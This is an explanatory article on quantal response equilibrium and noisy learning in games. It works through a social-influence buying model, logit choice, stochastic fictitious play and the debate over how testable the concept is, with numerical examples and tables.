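# Quantal response equilibrium, noisy learning and collective outcomes

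## Choice rules, learning and equilibrium

Quantal response equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's gain depends on what others do. It describes players who make mistakes, but make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and who allow for everyone's mistakes in their expectations. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995 as a generalization of Nash equilibrium, in which nobody makes mistakes. Economists have since used it mostly to analyse laboratory experiments, where people respond to incentives but their choices are quite noisy.

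The theory of learning in games starts with how people adjust their behaviour from one round to the next and derives where that adjustment leads, which may or may not be an equilibrium. Connecting the two fields requires a few concepts from each, which we can introduce with a single model.

### A population deciding whether to buy

In every round, each of N people decides whether to buy one unit of a good at a fixed price. Not buying pays zero. Buying pays

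s = δ + x + jη

where δ is the average appeal of the good net of its price, x is the person's own taste (zero on average across the population), η is the fraction of people who buy, and j is the strength of social influence. The model comes from Semeshenko, Gordon and Nadal (2007), in *Collective states in social systems with interacting learning agents*, who simulated populations learning to play it. They measure everything in standard deviations of people's willingness to pay. A δ of −2 therefore means that the price is two standard deviations above what the average person would pay if nobody else bought.

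Semeshenko and colleagues assume j is positive, as with a telephone network that becomes more useful as more people join. With a negative j, the same formula models crowding, as in a bar that people enjoy less when it is full.

When δ = −1 and j = 2, a person with x = 0.5 gets a payoff of −0.5 + 2η from buying, which is positive only if more than a quarter of the population buys. The person has to decide before knowing η, and so uses the expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If η is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the expected payoff from buying is 0.1. This is better than the zero payoff from not buying, even though buying leads to a loss half the time.

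"Buy" and "don't buy" are pure strategies, and a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines an equilibrium using sets of strategies, one for each player. One set counters another if each of its strategies gives its player the highest expected payoff possible against the other players' strategies in the second set. A Nash equilibrium is a set that counters itself, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nash used a fixed-point theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

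In a large population the condition takes a simple form. A person gains from buying if x > −δ − jη, so at equilibrium

η = the share of people with x > −δ − jη

The fraction of buyers, η, appears on both sides of the equation because if everyone expects η, the fraction who then want to buy must also be η. The number of solutions depends on the parameters. Semeshenko and colleagues use a distribution of tastes with many people at the low end and few at the high end. With j = 1 and δ = −0.5, their equation has one solution, with about 42% of people buying. With j = 4 and δ = −2, there are two stable equilibria, one with about 7% buying and one with everybody buying. Nash's definition gives no way to choose between them.

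Mixed strategies are easiest to see when j is negative. Suppose there are two people, δ + x = 1 for both, j = −2, and η counts only the other person. A person who buys alone gets a payoff of 1, and if both buy, each gets −1. In two of the equilibria, exactly one person buys. In the third, each buys with probability one half. The expected payoff from buying is then 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, the same as from staying out, so neither can do better by changing. This equilibrium is slightly odd, because each person is indifferent and has no positive reason to choose one half over any other probability.

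Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out in *Learning and Equilibrium* that rationality is not enough to bring players to a Nash equilibrium, because they must also all expect the same equilibrium. In experiments, however, play is often much closer to equilibrium after several rounds than in the first, which suggests that people get there by learning. Nash offered a similar explanation in his "mass-action" interpretation, which the forum essay *evolution and the low road to nash* quotes. In this interpretation, participants only need to gather experience of which strategies do well, without knowing the whole game or reasoning their way through it.

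### How payoffs become an attraction

A model of learning has two distinct parts. The learning rule turns past payoffs into a current estimate of how good each option is, and the decision rule turns that estimate into a choice. Familiar names for learning models often cover both parts. For example, Sandholm (2007), in *Evolution and Learning in Games*, describes reinforcement learners as people who choose each strategy with probability proportional to the total payoff it has earned them, which specifies both rules.

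The estimate is the attraction, a. With two options only the difference between them matters, and since not buying always pays zero, one number per person will do: how much better the person currently thinks buying is. In its basic form the learning rule is

a(t+1) = (1 − μ) a(t) + μ × (payoff in round t)

The learning rate μ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest payoff. If a person's attraction to buying starts at 1 and buying yields a payoff of 0.2 each round, then with μ = 0.5 the attraction moves to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3. The weight on a payoff from k rounds before the latest is μ(1 − μ)^k, which falls geometrically with k. After ten rounds, a learner with μ = 0.1 still gives 35% of the weight to their initial attraction, while a learner with μ = 0.5 gives it about 0.1%.

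People who did not buy earned nothing, but they may have some idea of what buying would have earned them. Semeshenko and colleagues account for this with a forgone-payoff weight Δ, also between 0 and 1. Buyers enter the full payoff s into the formula, and non-buyers enter Δs.

Suppose a non-buyer has an attraction of −0.4, buying would have yielded 0.6, and μ = 0.5. With Δ = 1, the attraction rises to 0.1 after one round, so the person now favours buying. With Δ = 0.5, it rises to −0.05 and then, if they stay out again and the payoff is unchanged, to 0.125, so the switch takes one round longer. With Δ = 0, it goes to −0.2, −0.1, −0.05 and so on, approaching zero but never becoming positive, because only buying provides evidence that could correct the person's pessimism.

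Semeshenko and colleagues call the case Δ = 1 fictitious play and the case Δ = 0 reinforcement learning. When Δ and μ are both 1, only the last round counts, and the rule becomes the Cournot best reply. They use "fictitious play" a little more loosely than the classical definition. In the version that Fudenberg and Levine describe, players track how often others have chosen each strategy and expect those frequencies to continue. Averaging past values of η in this way is equivalent here to averaging past payoffs, because the payoff is linear in η. But classical fictitious play weights all past rounds equally, so each new round matters less as the record grows, while a learner with a constant μ never stops reacting to the latest round.

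The use of an adjustable weight on forgone payoffs goes back to Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*. Their model includes reinforcement learning and a class of belief-based rules as special cases, and it lets attractions and accumulated experience decay at separate rates. When they fitted it to three sets of experimental data, they generally estimated a forgone-payoff weight of around 0.5, which suggests that players take forgone payoffs into account but give them less weight than the payoffs they receive.

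### From attraction to choice

The simplest decision rule is the sign rule, under which an agent buys if the attraction is positive and otherwise does not. An attraction of 0.001 leads to a purchase as surely as an attraction of 10, because only the sign matters.

The logit rule makes the choice probabilistic:

probability of buying = 1/(1 + exp(−βa))

The precision β sets how sharply choice responds to the attraction. The probability of buying is one half if either β or the attraction is zero. As β grows without limit, the logit rule approaches the sign rule. Each extra unit of attraction multiplies the odds of buying by exp(β), which is about 7.4 when β = 2. Precision only has meaning relative to the units of payoff, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β.

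Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the rule to work in psychology by Thurstone and Luce on experiments in which people compared two lights or two sounds and answered more erratically when the intensities were close. Luce's simplest model made the probability of a choice equal to its share of the total intensity. Applied to payoffs, this model breaks down when payoffs are negative, and adding a constant to every payoff changes the probabilities. For example, an option worth 1 against an alternative worth 2 gets a third of the choices, but if 10 is added to both, it gets 48%. In the buying model, any positive payoff from buying would make a purchase certain, because not buying has a payoff of zero. The logit formula avoids these problems because it depends only on the difference between payoffs.

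A third approach keeps the sign rule but adds errors at a fixed rate. In *Imperfect best-response mechanisms* (2012), a player picks the best response except with probability ε, and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all the options, the best one included. With two options the player therefore makes a mistake with probability ε/2. (Some versions make the erring player choose among the other options only, so that the mistake rate is ε itself.)

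The table gives the probability of buying under each of the rules.

| Attraction | Sign rule | Logit rule, β = 2 | Uniform errors, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 55% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 88% | 95% |
| 3 | 100% | 99.8% | 95% |

If the attraction accurately estimates the payoff from buying, the table also shows how much the chooser loses through mistakes. When buying would gain 0.1, a logit chooser wrongly stays out 45% of the time and loses 0.045 a round on average. With 3 at stake, the same chooser almost never errs and loses about 0.007. Under uniform errors, the chooser errs equally often whatever the stake, so the average loss grows in proportion to it, from 0.005 to 0.15.

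The gap between uniform and logit errors widens as noise falls. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) expresses both in terms of precision, β. A uniform-error player makes a mistake with probability exp(−β) whatever the loss, while a logit player makes a mistake with loss d with probability 1/(1 + exp(βd)). At β = 10, the uniform rate is about one in 22,000. The logit rate is the same for a loss of 1, but it is 27% for a loss of 0.1 and roughly one in ten trillion for a loss of 3. The laboratory data in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* favour errors that depend on the size of the loss, since deviations from the best response were rarer when the loss was larger.

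### Stationary states and fixed outcomes

If people choose by the sign rule and their attractions stop changing sign, the same people buy in every round, so the outcome is fixed. Under the logit rule the outcome cannot become fixed, because everyone keeps some chance of choosing either way. The statistics of their choices can still stabilize.

If 1,000 people each independently buy with probability one half in every round, individuals switch constantly and the number of buyers varies, staying between roughly 470 and 530 in 95% of rounds. But the distribution of that number is the same in the thousandth round as in the tenth. This is a stationary state, a long-run regime whose statistics no longer change, though individual choices may. Sandholm describes the corresponding stationary distribution as the proportion of time that the process spends in each state of the population.

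*Stochastic stability in spatial games* explains that when players respond to the current state of play, both uniform errors and logit choice lead to exactly one stationary distribution. Since every choice has some probability, the population can get from any state to any other, and in the very long run its starting point stops mattering. The distribution may still have two separate peaks, for instance near 7% and near 100% buying, and a population might stay near one of them for a very long time. Sandholm cautions that when the population is large or errors are rare, play can remain for long periods in states that it will eventually leave according to the long-run theory.

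Averages can also mislead by making a permanent failure to coordinate look like an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine retell an example in which two players each choose A or B and earn 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Both use fictitious play and begin with the same slight expectation that the other will choose B, so both choose A. That shifts their expectations towards A, so both then choose B, and the pattern repeats for ever. Each player chooses A half the time, as in the game's mixed Nash equilibrium, but they earn nothing, whereas players who randomized independently would earn ½ a round on average.

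### What repeated play leads to

Researchers disagree about what repeated play by imperfect choosers leads to, and part of the disagreement is over what an equilibrium is. Wallace and Young (2015), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, distinguish between equilibrium as consistency between beliefs and strategies and equilibrium as a rest point of a process in a large population. Goeree and colleagues define quantal response equilibrium in the first sense, as a state in which beliefs match the noisy choices they produce, so there is nothing left to learn. Semeshenko and colleagues start from the learning process and report that populations of probabilistic choosers reach a fluctuating regime that is generally close to a quantal response equilibrium. When their learners follow the sign rule instead, the outcome can depend heavily on initial guesses and on what non-buyers find out. Pangallo,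 Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, doubt that we should generally expect a rest point. They show that even with two players and two strategies each, learners who adapt quickly may cycle indefinitely or behave chaotically.

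## Quantal response equilibrium as a theory of payoff-sensitive mistakes

In a Nash equilibrium, nobody chooses an option that pays less than another, however small the difference. Game theorists had relaxed this assumption before 1995, but mostly to choose among Nash equilibria or justify them. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) recounts how Selten used small random errors, or "trembles", to discard equilibria that a rare mistake would upset. Harsanyi added small private disturbances to payoffs to explain why people might appear to randomize. Both were interested in what happens as the noise shrinks to zero. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, instead kept the noise in their model. Their players choose according to the kind of statistical model that economists fit to individual decisions, and assume that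 everyone else does the same.

In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues give a statistical reason for assigning every choice some probability. When Nash equilibrium predicts a single choice, one observation of any other choice gives the whole theory a likelihood of zero. Quantal response equilibrium avoids this problem. It replaces best responses with what the primer calls "better responses", but keeps Nash's requirement that people's expectations about one another are correct on average.

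### Beliefs that match noisy choices

A quantal response function takes the expected payoffs of a player's options and returns the probability that the player chooses each one. Those payoffs depend on the other players' choice probabilities. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of choice probabilities that is a fixed point. If everyone expects these probabilities and responds noisily to the resulting expected payoffs, they choose with the same probabilities.

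In the buying model, if a large number of people all have the same taste (x = 0), a logit QRE satisfies

η = 1/(1 + exp(−β(δ + jη)))

If δ = −1 and j = 0.5, buying always loses money, so nobody buys in the Nash equilibrium. When β = 2, 11.9% would still buy by mistake if people expected nobody to buy. Their purchases raise the payoff from −1 to −0.94, and at that payoff 13.2% would buy. Repeating the calculation leads to 13.4%, where the expected and actual fractions agree.

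The feedback is weak here, but it can be very strong in other games. Goeree and colleagues give the example of the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount of money and the one with the lower claim gets a bonus. In some versions of the game, both players claim the minimum in Nash equilibrium, while the logit QRE puts almost all the probability on claims near the maximum.

By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a QRE exists if choice probabilities change continuously with expected payoffs. In the buying example, we can graph the fraction who would buy against the fraction they expect to buy. The curve starts above zero and ends below one without any jumps, so it must cross the diagonal. Each crossing is an equilibrium, and there may be more than one.

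At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and any limit of logit QREs as β goes to infinity is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not the limit of any logit QREs. McKelvey and Palfrey also found that the logit version selects a single Nash equilibrium in almost every game. One finds it by starting from the equal probabilities at β = 0 and following the equilibrium continuously as β rises.

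Suppose two players each earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. When each tosses a coin, choosing A earns 1 on average and choosing B earns 0.5, so the path moves towards A from the start and ends with both choosing A. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, show that in many coordination games with two players and two options, this selection does not require logit noise.

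### Two derivations of the logit rule

The logit rule can come from random disturbances to payoffs. Let a be the expected gain from buying. Suppose the payoff from buying also contains a random term ε₁/β and the payoff from not buying a random term ε₂/β, and the person takes whichever total is higher. The person then buys if

ε₂ − ε₁ < βa

The probability of buying is F(βa), where F(x) is the probability that ε₂ − ε₁ is less than x. If the disturbances are normally distributed, this is the probit model.

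The logit rule requires independent disturbances from the double exponential distribution, in which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). If ε₁ = x, the person buys with probability exp(−exp(−x − βa)). To average over all values of x, multiply by the density of ε₁, which is exp(−x) exp(−exp(−x)), and integrate. Substituting u = exp(−x) gives

∫₀^∞ exp(−u(1 + exp(−βa))) du = 1/(1 + exp(−βa))

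The same rule also describes a person who faces no disturbances but finds it costly to choose precisely. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For someone who buys with probability p, it is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is zero if the choice is certain and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 at p = ½. Suppose the person picks p to maximize pa + H/β. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so

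a − (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0

and solving for p gives the logit rule again. With a = 1 and β = 2, the best p is 88%. Compared with buying for certain, the person gives up 0.12 of expected payoff and gains 0.18 from the entropy term.

Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium*, interpret this kind of term as a penalty for departing from a default behaviour, such as choosing at random. The penalty is then weighted by 1/β, so people with a high β face only a small penalty for choosing precisely.

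The two derivations differ in what they suggest about the noise. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that a payoff disturbance could be an error in working out what an option is worth, or something the player cares about that the model leaves out. Someone who buys when a is negative may therefore have made a mistake, or may have had a reason to buy that day which the economist did not know about. Under the second interpretation, nobody makes mistakes, and the QRE is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which each player privately knows their own disturbances. According to the 2018 primer, economists who apply the theory more often think of the noise as unobserved factors of this kind.

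The entropy derivation fits more naturally with error, because the person has no hidden reason to prefer either option and tolerates some mistakes because avoiding them would take too much effort. Both derivations lead to the same formula, so choice frequencies alone cannot show which is right. The difference matters mainly for judging how well off people are. Repeated choices help to separate noise from lasting tastes. In the buying model, a person with a high x tends to buy in every round, while a fresh disturbance each round makes the same person switch.

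### A worked example

The following game is a lopsided version of matching pennies. Each cell gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let U be the probability that Row chooses Up and L the probability that Column chooses Left. Up earns Row 4L on average and Down earns 1 − L, so Row's gain from choosing Up is 5L − 1. Left earns Column 1 − U and Right earns U, so Column's gain from choosing Left is 1 − 2U.

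In every cell, one of the players would rather switch, so there is no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Both players must therefore mix, which they will do only if they are indifferent between their actions. Row is indifferent when Column plays L 20% of the time, and Column is indifferent when Row plays U 50% of the time. These probabilities give the only Nash equilibrium.

It is not a logit QRE, because an indifferent logit player chooses each option half the time and Column would therefore choose Left 50% of the time. At β = 1, the QRE has to satisfy

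U = 1/(1 + exp(−(5L − 1)))

L = 1/(1 + exp(−(1 − 2U)))

The solution is U ≈ 72% and L ≈ 39%. As a check, L = 0.391 makes Row's gain from Up 0.955, which the logit rule turns into a 72.2% chance of Up. With that chance of Up, Column's gain from Left is −0.444, which gives a 39.1% chance of Left. Solving the same equations for other values of β gives the path from 50–50 random choice to Nash equilibrium.

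| Precision β | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 46% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% |
| 2 | 72% | 29% |
| 5 | 63% | 22% |
| 20 | 53% | 20% |
| Infinite | 50% | 20% |

Row chooses Up half the time at both ends of the path but considerably more often in between. A simple average of Nash play and coin tossing would leave Up at 50% throughout. Uniform errors at a rate of 10% would not move either player from the Nash frequencies, because players could adjust the rest of their mixing to compensate. Up becomes more common in the QRE because players make a mistake less often when it would reduce their payoff more. Column's errors make Left more frequent than 20%, which gives Up a higher expected payoff than Down, so Row chooses Up more often.

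Suppose Row's payoff at Up-Left rises from 4 to 9. In the Nash equilibrium, Row still chooses Up 50% of the time, because Row's mixing has to keep Column indifferent and Column's payoffs have not changed. Column now chooses Left 10% of the time instead of 20%. Row's lack of response to the higher payoff is one of the less intuitive features of mixed equilibria.

In the logit QRE at β = 1, Up rises from 72% to 89% and Left falls from 39% to 31%. Row chooses Up more often because it pays more. Column reacts by moving towards Right, which reduces Row's gain but cannot cancel the effect entirely. If Up returned to its old frequency, Column would return to its old frequency of Left, and Row would then want to choose Up more often than before because it now pays more. Goeree and colleagues use this argument to prove that the own-payoff effect holds for a much wider class of response functions than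 logit, and cite several experiments with games of this type in which it appears.

### Can QRE explain anything?

The main objection to QRE is that it is too flexible. Haile and colleagues proved that if researchers can choose any distribution for the disturbances, any pattern of behaviour in a single game can be a QRE, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the disturbances must average zero and be independent across options, or if they must have the same distribution for every option but may be correlated.

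For example, suppose a person chooses between option 1, which pays 1, and option 2, which pays 2. The disturbance to option 2 is always zero, and the disturbance to option 1 is +2 with probability 90% and −18 with probability 10%. Both disturbances average zero, yet the person chooses option 1, the worse option, 90% of the time.

Giving both options' disturbances the same distribution does not solve the problem. Suppose the disturbance to option 2 is uniformly distributed between −10 and 10. The disturbance to option 1 is the same number plus 2, except that totals above 10 wrap around to the bottom of the range. The two distributions are identical, but option 1 gets the larger disturbance 90% of the time and is chosen whenever it does.

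Haile and colleagues say that this does not refute QRE. Their concern is that if the noise can take any form, a close match between a QRE and the data from one game is no evidence for the theory, no matter how many times people played the game.

The 2018 primer replies that almost nobody uses QRE in this form. In applications, researchers assume that disturbances are independent and identically distributed across options. With two options, each disturbance is then equally likely to be the larger one, so options with equal payoffs each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and the better option always has more than a 50% chance. Both examples above violate this assumption.

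Goeree and colleagues had already offered a more general answer in 2005, which was to put restrictions on the response function directly. They call a quantal response function regular if it meets four conditions:

- **Interiority:** every option has a positive probability.
- **Continuity:** probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- **Responsiveness:** an option becomes more likely if its expected payoff rises and the others stay the same.
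- **Monotonicity:** options with higher expected payoffs are more likely than options with lower ones.

A regular QRE is a fixed point of such functions, and it needs no assumption about where the noise comes from.

These conditions already exclude most outcomes of the game above. If Column played Left less than 20% of the time, Down would give Row a higher payoff than Up, so Row would play Up less than 50% of the time. Left would then give Column a higher payoff, so Column would have to play Left more than 50% of the time, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out other combinations and leaves only those with Up between 50% and 100% and Left between 20% and 50%, which make up 15% of all possible outcomes.

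Friedman and Mauersberger narrow this down further by assuming that both players respond to payoff differences in the same way. The player with more at stake must then choose the better option more reliably than the other player, which leaves about 8% of the game's possible outcomes. The logit QREs form a single curve within that area.

The theory rules out more in some games than in others. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more, a symmetric QRE with identically distributed disturbances can produce any cooperation rate below 50%, so fitting the observed rate is only weak support for the theory. Monotonicity is also a stronger assumption than it seems. Goeree and colleagues consider three options paying 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal disturbances that have a variance of 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the others. The worst option is then chosen about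 a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never. They know of no systematic evidence that people behave like this, but the disturbances themselves are not especially unusual.

Both sides therefore agree that QRE makes testable predictions only in combination with assumptions about the noise. How strict a test is depends on whether those assumptions stay the same from one game to the next. Estimating β in one version of matching pennies and using it to predict behaviour in the next is a stricter test than estimating a new β each time, which makes the data easier to fit. The 2018 primer says that using the same model for all treatments is the norm, whereas Haile and colleagues found that researchers typically estimated a new value for each. Haile and colleagues propose tests that compare behaviour across games while limiting how much the disturbances can change.

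### When people differ in precision

So far everyone has had the same β, but people in a real population probably differ. Golman (2011), in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, finds that under weak conditions a mixed population has a "representative agent", whose choice probabilities always match the population's average. If everyone in the population has a regular response function, the representative agent does too, so the restrictions of regular QRE still hold for the population's average choice probabilities.

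When people differ in their precision β, their average choices do not follow a single logit rule. Suppose half the population has β = 0.5 and the other half has β = 5. When buying would gain 0.2, about 63% of them buy, as if everyone had β = 2.6. When it would gain 2, about 87% buy, as if everyone had β = 0.9. A researcher who fitted a logit rule to each situation separately would conclude that people become less precise as the stakes rise, even though nobody's precision has changed. Both estimates are also below the true average of 2.75. Golman reports a general result from a companion paper that ignoring differences between people makes them look less rational than they are on average.

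With four or more options, the representative agent's disturbances cannot be independent and identically distributed, even if each person's are, unless people's noise is effectively the same. Someone with a large disturbance to one option is more likely to be a noisy person, so their other disturbances are also likely to be large. Disturbances to different options are therefore not independent in the population as a whole. This weakens the defence of QRE that relies on independent disturbances, at least for data pooled across people. Golman recommends using the regularity conditions instead.

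### Beyond the logit form

Friedman and Mauersberger describe the logit form as somewhat arbitrary. Deriving it from an entropy cost does not change this, because the choice of entropy is arbitrary too. Shukla and colleagues allow any convex cost. Each player maximizes expected payoff minus the cost of their choice probabilities, so an equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game with the costs included in the payoffs. They use this to prove that an equilibrium always exists.

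One cost in this class is half the sum of the squared probabilities, divided by β. With two options, the probability of buying becomes ½ + βa/2, capped at 0 and 1. At β = 2, a person who would gain 0.1 buys 60% of the time, and one who would gain 1 always buys. People still make mistakes under this rule, but never when the loss would be large enough. The rule is not regular, because it can give some options zero probability, and a single choice of such an option would again refute the model.

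Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, change the disturbances instead. Their example is a retailer who picks a price each period and sees the profit only at that price. Over time the retailer can learn how uncertain profits are at each price, but not whether high profits at one price tend to coincide with high profits at another. Gui and Taşkesen assume that people optimistically believe in the correlation that makes the best available option look as good as possible on average. People then choose as in an ordinary QRE whose disturbances have that correlation. The result can be the logit rule or a rule that gives poor options zero probability, depending on the distributions of the individual disturbances.

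Part of the motivation for the optimistic model is a well-known weakness of logit. If a bus and a train are equally good, logit gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. But if half the buses are painted another colour and counted as a separate option, logit gives each of the three options a one-third chance, and the train loses passengers for no good reason. Gui and Taşkesen use simulated data to illustrate that the optimistic model can capture people's tendency to treat near-copies as one option.

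The extra flexibility brings back the problem Haile and colleagues identified. If the set of beliefs people may hold is unrestricted, the optimistic model can fit anything, just as unrestricted QRE can. Gui and Taşkesen show that the model becomes testable again once the distribution of each option's disturbance is fixed and only the correlation between the disturbances is left open.

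## How learners who choose noisily arrive at a quantal response equilibrium

People may be able to reach a QRE without computing it. If they keep a running estimate of each option's payoff and choose noisily based on those estimates, their choice probabilities can drift to a QRE. On this view, the equilibrium describes where a learning process settles. To play the equilibrium of the lopsided matching pennies game deliberately, Row would need to know Column's payoffs and precision and then solve two equations at once, which hardly anyone does.

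### From payoffs to the equilibrium equation

Take the buying model with a large population of people who all have the same taste (x = 0). They choose by the logit rule, and forgone payoffs count in full (Δ = 1), so buyers and non-buyers enter the same payoff s into the learning rule. We can rearrange that rule as

a(t+1) − a(t) = μ(s(t) − a(t))

Each round, the attraction closes a fraction μ of the gap between itself and the latest payoff. The payoff varies because the fraction of buyers varies. If μ is small, however, the attraction barely moves over ten or twenty rounds, so choice probabilities barely change and the ups and downs in the payoff mostly cancel. What remains is a drift towards the expected payoff, which stops when

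a = δ + jη

Here η is the expected fraction of buyers. Since everyone buys with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βa)), that probability is also the expected fraction of buyers. Substituting for a gives

η = 1/(1 + exp(−β(δ + jη)))

which is the QRE equation. If tastes differ, each person's attraction settles on their own expected payoff, δ + x + jη, and the same argument applies person by person.

With δ = −1, j = 0.5 and β = 2, 13.4% of people buy in the QRE. Suppose everyone starts with an attraction of zero and learns at rate μ = 0.1. Half of them buy at first, so the payoff is −0.75 and the attraction falls to −0.075. The table shows how the process continues, ignoring chance variation.

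| Rounds played | Attraction | Probability of buying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | −0.54 | 25% |
| 20 | −0.77 | 18% |
| 50 | −0.92 | 14% |
| Limit | −0.93 | 13.4% |

We can also follow the choice probabilities directly, as *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) does for any number of options. With two options, the probability p of buying changes at the rate

dp/dt = βμ p(1 − p)[s − (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p))]

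The first term in the brackets pushes p towards the better option and the second pulls it back towards one half. They balance at the p that maximizes expected payoff plus 1/β times the entropy. In the long run, these learners therefore behave as if they were weighing payoffs against a penalty for choosing precisely, although their learning rule contains no such penalty. Computer scientists call this process smooth Q-learning, because they call an attraction a Q-value.

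### Replacing a random process by its average motion

The claim that ups and downs "mostly cancel" needs a proof, and most of the proofs use a method known as stochastic approximation. Bravo (2011), in *An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games*, gives a clear account of it. Write each update as

change in attractions = step size × (average motion + noise)

The average motion is the expected change given the current attractions, which in the buying model is the expected payoff minus the attraction. The noise is the remainder, which averages zero. Researchers drop the noise, treat the average motion as a differential equation, and use that equation's behaviour to work out where the random process can end up.

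The usual conditions are that the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. The first condition lets learners escape their starting point. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, an attraction would never close more than half of its initial gap to a constant payoff. The second condition limits the total noise that enters the attractions. A step of 1/t in round t satisfies both conditions and weights all past rounds equally, as classical fictitious play does.

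A constant learning rate μ satisfies only the first condition. Learners with a small constant μ can stay close to a QRE, but they never stop fluctuating around it. The theorems that guarantee convergence therefore apply only to learners who react less and less to each new round.

The random process may not settle at the points where the average motion stops. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, describe a motion that runs clockwise around a circle and stops at a single point. Every path ends there without noise, but noise eventually pushes the process past that point and sends it around the circle again, over and over. To rule this out, researchers usually look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that rises along every path of the average motion until the path comes to rest. If such a function exists and some additional technical conditions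 hold, the random process also approaches the resting points.

### Stochastic fictitious play

*Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) tries to explain how people could learn to play a mixed equilibrium. In ordinary fictitious play, players' beliefs can approach the mixed equilibrium while their behaviour keeps jumping between pure strategies, because a small change in beliefs can completely change the best choice.

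Fudenberg and Kreps gave each player a fresh random shock to their payoffs in every round, which only that player sees. Players still form beliefs from the frequencies of past play and choose what is best for them given their shock, but their choices look random to everyone else. This is stochastic fictitious play, and its resting points are QREs whose response functions come from the distribution of the shocks. Fudenberg and Kreps studied two-by-two games with a single Nash equilibrium in which both players mix. They proved that behaviour in these games converges with probability one if the shocks meet some regularity conditions. *Learning Processes, Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems* extends the result to two-by-two games with several equilibria.

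Hofbauer and Sandholm went beyond two options. They first proved that the link between random disturbances and a cost of precision is not special to logit. Any sufficiently smooth distribution of disturbances leads to the same choice probabilities as some cost function. (The reverse is false with four or more options, as some cost functions match no disturbances.) Working with costs let them use Lyapunov functions to prove convergence in three kinds of games:

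- **Zero-sum games**, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.
- **Games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy**, a mix of all the options that does better than any slightly different mix that enters the population.
- **Potential games**, in which a single function tracks every player's incentives.

They used a different method for supermodular games, in which choosing a higher option becomes more attractive when others choose higher options. In these games, almost all paths of the average motion lead to a QRE, although a game may have several QREs.

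Their convergence results also hold if we rescale a player's payoffs or add a fixed bonus to one of the player's own options, because changing the disturbances can have the same effect. In the lopsided matching pennies game, Row's gain from Up is 5L − 1 and Column's gain from Left is 1 − 2U. If we divide Row's payoffs by 5 and Column's by 2, the gains become L − 0.2 and 0.5 − U. Apart from the constants, these are the gains in a zero-sum game where Column pays Row 1 whenever Row chooses Up and Column chooses Left. Two logit players with β = 1 who learn by stochastic fictitious play will therefore converge to 72% Up and 39% Left, circling this equilibrium as they approach it.

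In some games, noise allows learning to settle. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* studies networks of players whose payoffs, suitably weighted, always sum to zero. If everyone chooses noisily, there is exactly one QRE, and the average motion of smooth Q-learning approaches it exponentially fast. Without noise, two players of rock-paper-scissors circle the equilibrium indefinitely. In simulations, noise from just one of them stopped the cycling. But Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that stochastic fictitious play, which is also noisy, fails to converge in a three-player version of matching pennies.

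### Potential games

A game is a potential game if a single function of everyone's choices, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever only that player switches options. In a weighted potential game, the two changes only need to be proportional, and the ratio can differ between players.

The buying model is a potential game whatever the sign of j. Suppose there are three people, with δ = −1, j = 2 and x = 0. For each person, η is the share of the other two who buy. Buying pays −1 if neither of the others buys, 0 if one does and 1 if both do. The potential is 0 with no buyers, −1 with one, −1 with two and 0 with three. When the third person joins two buyers, for example, that person's payoff and the potential both rise by 1. The potential is highest when nobody buys and when everybody buys, and both are Nash equilibria.

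Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, prove that smooth Q-learning converges to a set of QREs in every weighted potential game, even if people differ in their precision. The Lyapunov function, which rises as people learn, is the expected potential plus each person's entropy divided by their β. With three buyers who all have β = 1, the entropy terms dominate, and the only peak is where each person buys half the time. At β = 4 there are two peaks, one where each person buys about 2% of the time and one where each buys about 98% of the time. Where learners start determines which peak they reach.

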